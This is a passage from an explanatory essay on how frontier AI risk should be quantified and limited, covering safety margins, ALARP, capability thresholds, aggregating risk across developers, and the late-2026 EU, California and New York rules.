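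If risk is rated in words, a developer could only add a margin by requiring a rating one step better than the limit, such as "very low" when the limit is "low". Unless the words are defined, nobody knows how much protection the extra step gives. Under the Code, the margin should also reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Developers can measure that accuracy only if past assessments were specific enough to be proven wrong.

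Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

### Tolerability regions

With a single limit, a tiny change in an estimate can turn a permitted activity into a forbidden one. Many industries therefore use two limits, which create three regions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that for British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

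Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The rule comes from a 1974 British law on workplace health and safety, and regulators now also apply it in shipping and aerospace.

Calculating how much a developer must spend on a safeguard requires estimates of probability and loss, which a rating of "high" does not provide. The invented risk B is a 2% chance per year of losing €50 billion, so a safeguard that halved the probability would reduce the expected loss by €500 million per year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the safeguard only if it cost less than that. If a regulator interpreted "grossly disproportionate" as three times the benefit, the developer would have to pay up to €1.5 billion per year.

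Critics call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") vague and say it can cause harmful caution and discourage innovation. A regulator could make it less vague by publishing how many times greater than its benefit a safety measure's cost must be before the measure can be rejected.

Operators can use tolerability regions without precise estimates. The middle region in the nuclear example spans a factor of 100, so an estimate of 0.001–0.01% per year falls entirely within it. The operator needs a narrower estimate only when the range crosses a limit. With a range of 0.005–0.05% per year, for example, which crosses the upper limit, the operator can't tell which rule applies.

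The nuclear figures don't transfer to AI catastrophes, because they limit each person's risk of death. A limit of 1 in a million per year would allow AI to expose all 8 billion people in the world to that risk, causing an expected 8,000 deaths per year. It would also allow a 1 in a million chance per year that everyone dies at once.

Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. For an event with 1,000 deaths, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a probability of 1 in a million per year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower. Better accident data would not show which limit is right, because each reflects a judgement about how much safety is worth.

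### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose using numerical limits indirectly. In their approach, a regulator or company first sets a numerical risk threshold. Analysts then work out how an AI model could cause harm and which capabilities would push the risk over that threshold. Those capabilities become capability thresholds, and staff test for them before each important decision.

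The earlier invented example of biological attacks shows how this could work. Ten people a year try to use a model for an attack. If the risk threshold is a 0.1% chance of a successful attack per year, each attempt can have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model that gives attackers a better chance than that needs safeguards. If it raises their chance to 1 in 50, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of attempts.

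The company can now test the model and the safeguards without estimating the whole risk again. Testers who made about 600 attempts without getting through could be 95% confident that the safeguards met the target, provided their attempts resembled real ones. But the tests wouldn't reveal an error in the assumed number of attackers. If 100 people tried each year instead of ten, the true risk would be about ten times the threshold.

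Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from a risk threshold. A company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same unit, and spend its safety budget where it reduces the most harm. It also commits to a limit in advance, which makes it harder to accept whatever risk it later estimates. Capability thresholds that ignore probability can be too strict, because few attackers may have access to the model or society may have strong defences.

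Koessler and colleagues nevertheless don't want decisions to rest on risk estimates alone, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose technology has countless effects, and that someone would have to decide which of them count. An estimate above the threshold could therefore trigger something milder than a ban, such as more tests or a duty to notify the company's board or the regulator.

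The proposal would also let a company keep a capability threshold that appears too lax based on its own risk estimates, if the model offers large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimates. This exception is the weakest part of the proposal. An unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high, and a company will look harder for faults in an estimate that delays a product. A stricter version would let companies use risk estimates to tighten a capability threshold but not to loosen it, though this would lead to some unnecessary caution.

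### Who should set the limit?

SaferAI, which produced the cyberattack estimates, wants stronger limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should set society's tolerance for AI risk through a democratic process, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures. The tolerance should eventually be expressed as a number, calculated as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is feasible, SaferAI suggests setting a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

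This mixed format doesn't require putting a price on the harm, but the scenario must still be specific. "Damage critical infrastructure" could mean one broken transformer or a national blackout, and few people would accept the same probability for both.

Like Koessler and colleagues, SaferAI would translate the limit into capability thresholds, each with a minimum standard for safeguards. In its fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking test requires a set level of security to keep the risk of an AI-enabled loss of $500 million to 1% per year. SaferAI concedes that current methods can hardly link capabilities and safeguards to a level of risk in this way. There is also little time to establish the link, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% in the same year.

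The two proposals differ most on what happens when a developer can't get the risk below the limit. SaferAI would stop development until the safeguards are good enough, while Koessler and colleagues would treat the estimate as one consideration among several. The case for a firm stop is that a delay costs money but can be reversed, while a catastrophe can't be. The case against it is that the choice of experts could determine the result. The 77 outbreak forecasts, for example, were spread widely on both sides of 0.1%, so a developer with that limit could pass or fail depending on whom it asked.

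In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute object to developers setting limits at all. They follow Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate a technology's effects and society's representatives should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over both tasks. In their view, companies use fear of an arms race with China to justify faster military use of AI with weaker safety standards.

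They also criticise the wording of the companies' targets. One published target for a safety argument is that models do not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but it does not define a catastrophe or give a maximum probability, so an engineer cannot show that a system meets it. In established practice, engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the limit the system has to meet comes from outside that argument. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's framework derives its target from the safety case, so the company sets the standard it then claims to meet.

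Khlaaf and West's objection to undefined words is strong, and it applies equally to a rating of "low". Their alternative is harder to apply to the EU's rules. They want limits for particular uses, as in aviation, where each type of aircraft must meet requirements that suit its operation, but the Code covers general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Khlaaf and West also regard existential risks from AI as speculative and don't propose a limit for them.

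Khlaaf and West, Koessler and colleagues, and SaferAI all think public authorities should have the final say on acceptable risk, but they disagree about what companies should do in the meantime. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, and SaferAI wants them to publish their own tolerance after consulting the public. Khlaaf and West's argument implies that company limits may become the accepted standard before anyone has voted on them. That danger exists without numbers too, because every release implies that the company found some level of risk acceptable, and stating the level at least allows a parliament to reject it.

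There is little sign of the consultation that SaferAI asks for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for the process of setting its risk tolerance, and found no evidence that the company had asked the public or a regulator how much risk is acceptable.

### Adding risks across developers and years

Society faces the combined risk from all developers for as long as they operate. If each of *n* developers has a probability *p* per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* years is:

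P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

The result depends heavily on what "low" means.

| Meaning of "low", per year | Five developers, one year | Five developers, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A government that expected a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years would probably act very differently from one that expected 0.5%. But five reports could all describe the risk as "low" whether the probability was 40% or 0.5%.

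The formula assumes that the developers' risks are independent and stay constant. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but anyone who has numbers can change them. Suppose "low" means 1%:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Independent and constant | 39.5% |
| All five catastrophes happen together or not at all | 9.6% |
| Independent, and each risk grows by a fifth every year | 73% |
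| Independent, and each risk halves every year | 9.5% |

The risks could be linked if, for example, one technique let attackers defeat every company's safeguards. They could also grow as models become more capable, or shrink as safeguards improve. Governments would presumably change the rules after a first catastrophe, but this doesn't affect the table because it only covers whether a first one happens.

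Each developer's number must also cover only the risk that developer adds. Adding up five developers' estimates of "absolute" risk, Anthropic's term for the industry-wide danger, would count much of the same danger five times.

Regulators could use the calculation in reverse to divide a total among developers, which they couldn't do with a rating such as "low". If the EU accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe per year from the whole industry, five developers could each have about 0.2%, and fifteen could each have about 0.07%. SaferAI describes a similar "budget" within a single company, which could allow more risk from cyberattacks if it allowed less from other dangers.

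Limits on separate dangers from one model also add up. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A developer that divided its risks into more categories while keeping the same limit for each would allow itself more risk overall. Measure 4.1 calls for a judgement on overall systemic risk, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often contain no criteria for overall risk or leave them implicit.

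### Harms without a common unit

Deaths and financial losses can each be totalled, but there is no obvious way to convert a violation of someone's rights into either. The Code largely avoids this problem. Developers must consider fundamental rights as one of five types of risk when they look for systemic risks. But according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the four risks that every signatory has to assess make almost no reference to rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation.

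Capability tiers work poorly for risks to fundamental rights. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a model's test performance doesn't reveal these risks. For instance, whether a model discriminates against benefit claimants depends on how an agency uses it and whether claimants can appeal.

Converting every harm into euros would hide important differences. Suppose one model poses risk B, with an expected loss of €1 billion per year. Another wrongly denies benefits to 100,000 people every year, and an analyst values each denial at €10,000. Both totals are €1 billion per year, but the first model will probably do no harm this year, while the second will certainly harm 100,000 people, who may be entitled to a remedy whatever the total is.

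A single total also allows trade-offs that many people would reject. If one model had both problems, its developer could halve the probability of B, let wrongful denials rise by 50,000 and report no change in the total. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established principle, "globally at least equivalent", that allows one risk to get worse if another improves by at least as much. This may be reasonable for two kinds of property damage, but if it were applied to rights, a company could offset discrimination against one group with better cybersecurity for another.

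A better format would measure each harm in its own unit and set a separate limit for each, such as a maximum probability of mass deaths and a maximum number of wrongful denials. Regulators already use separate limits to protect particular groups. According to Koessler and colleagues, oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. If each risk has its own limit, exceeding any one of them rules out the model. That suits risks to rights, but a model with ten different risks of mass death, each just below its limit, would pass. A regulator would therefore also need to total the harms that can be measured in the same unit, such as deaths.

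### Who chooses the label, and can anyone disprove it?

The developer usually writes the risk estimate, the criteria for accepting it and many of the tests. It also profits from releasing the model, so it has an incentive to understate the risk. California's SB 53 is meant to counter this incentive by forbidding "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith (AGORA's copy of the law).

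A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company's rating of "low" was false, because the company could say it had meant something else by the word. Events would rarely disprove a number either. If a company stated a risk of 0.1% per year and the true risk was 2%, there would still be an 82% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

Other evidence can contradict a company's numerical estimate. Investigators might find that its own staff had estimated a different figure, such as 3%. An outside tester might get past a filter in one attempt out of 20 after the company had assumed one in 200. Numbers therefore expose a company to correction and possibly to legal action, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer an adjective wherever the law allows one.

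Analysts can still manipulate numerical estimates. If a risk estimate is the product of four factors, lowering each by 20% reduces the result by 59%, and no single change need look suspicious. An analyst can also pick a short time period, a favourable baseline or optimistic experts. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds increase the incentive to produce low estimates, and that the calculation can give those estimates "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest giving each step to a different assessor, involving outsiders and having regulators check the results or make their own estimates. These remedies depend on having separate steps to check, whereas someone can improve a verbal rating just by choosing another word.

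Developers can manipulate capability thresholds too, by testing a model half-heartedly or rewriting the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves the threshold or just suits the developer.

The temptation to lower an estimate grows with the consequences of a high one. If a figure above 0.1% blocked a product worth billions, everyone involved would feel pressure to arrive at 0.09%. If it only led to more outside tests, they would feel less pressure. This is a good argument for the softer consequences that Koessler and colleagues propose, at least until regulators can check the figures themselves.

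Checking companies' risk percentages takes staff and expertise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law provides no systematic way to verify whether companies comply, so the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Requiring percentages without funding anyone to examine them would therefore achieve little.

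### What the rules required in late 2026

Neither the Code nor the two state laws below set a maximum acceptable risk or make numerical estimates compulsory.

| Rule | Who decides what is acceptable? | Format of the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons | Any adequate format, including one word |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Not specified |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Not specified in the amending bill |

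The Code requires the most explanation. Before release, a developer must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including its safety margins. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This description is useful even if the risk is rated in words, because a regulator can check whether the conditions have occurred.

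SB 53 requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The legislature wrote in the law's introduction that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective", but the law contains no standard format. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

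New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bill to amend it, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its wording on thresholds. The bill requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", a phrase missing from the Californian law, but lets them choose the format.

That could change without another legislative vote. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General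 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Technical standards could also determine the format. According to Ziosi and colleagues, international risk management standards allow verbal, semi-quantitative and numerical estimates. Under these standards, organisations should also express different risks on comparable scales and choose a format that suits the risk. SB 53 and the New York bill both require large developers to explain how they incorporate such standards, and the Code says signatories may be able to rely on them. If a future standard for general-purpose AI required a probability range and a time period, developers would have to use that format or explain how they had dealt with the standard instead.
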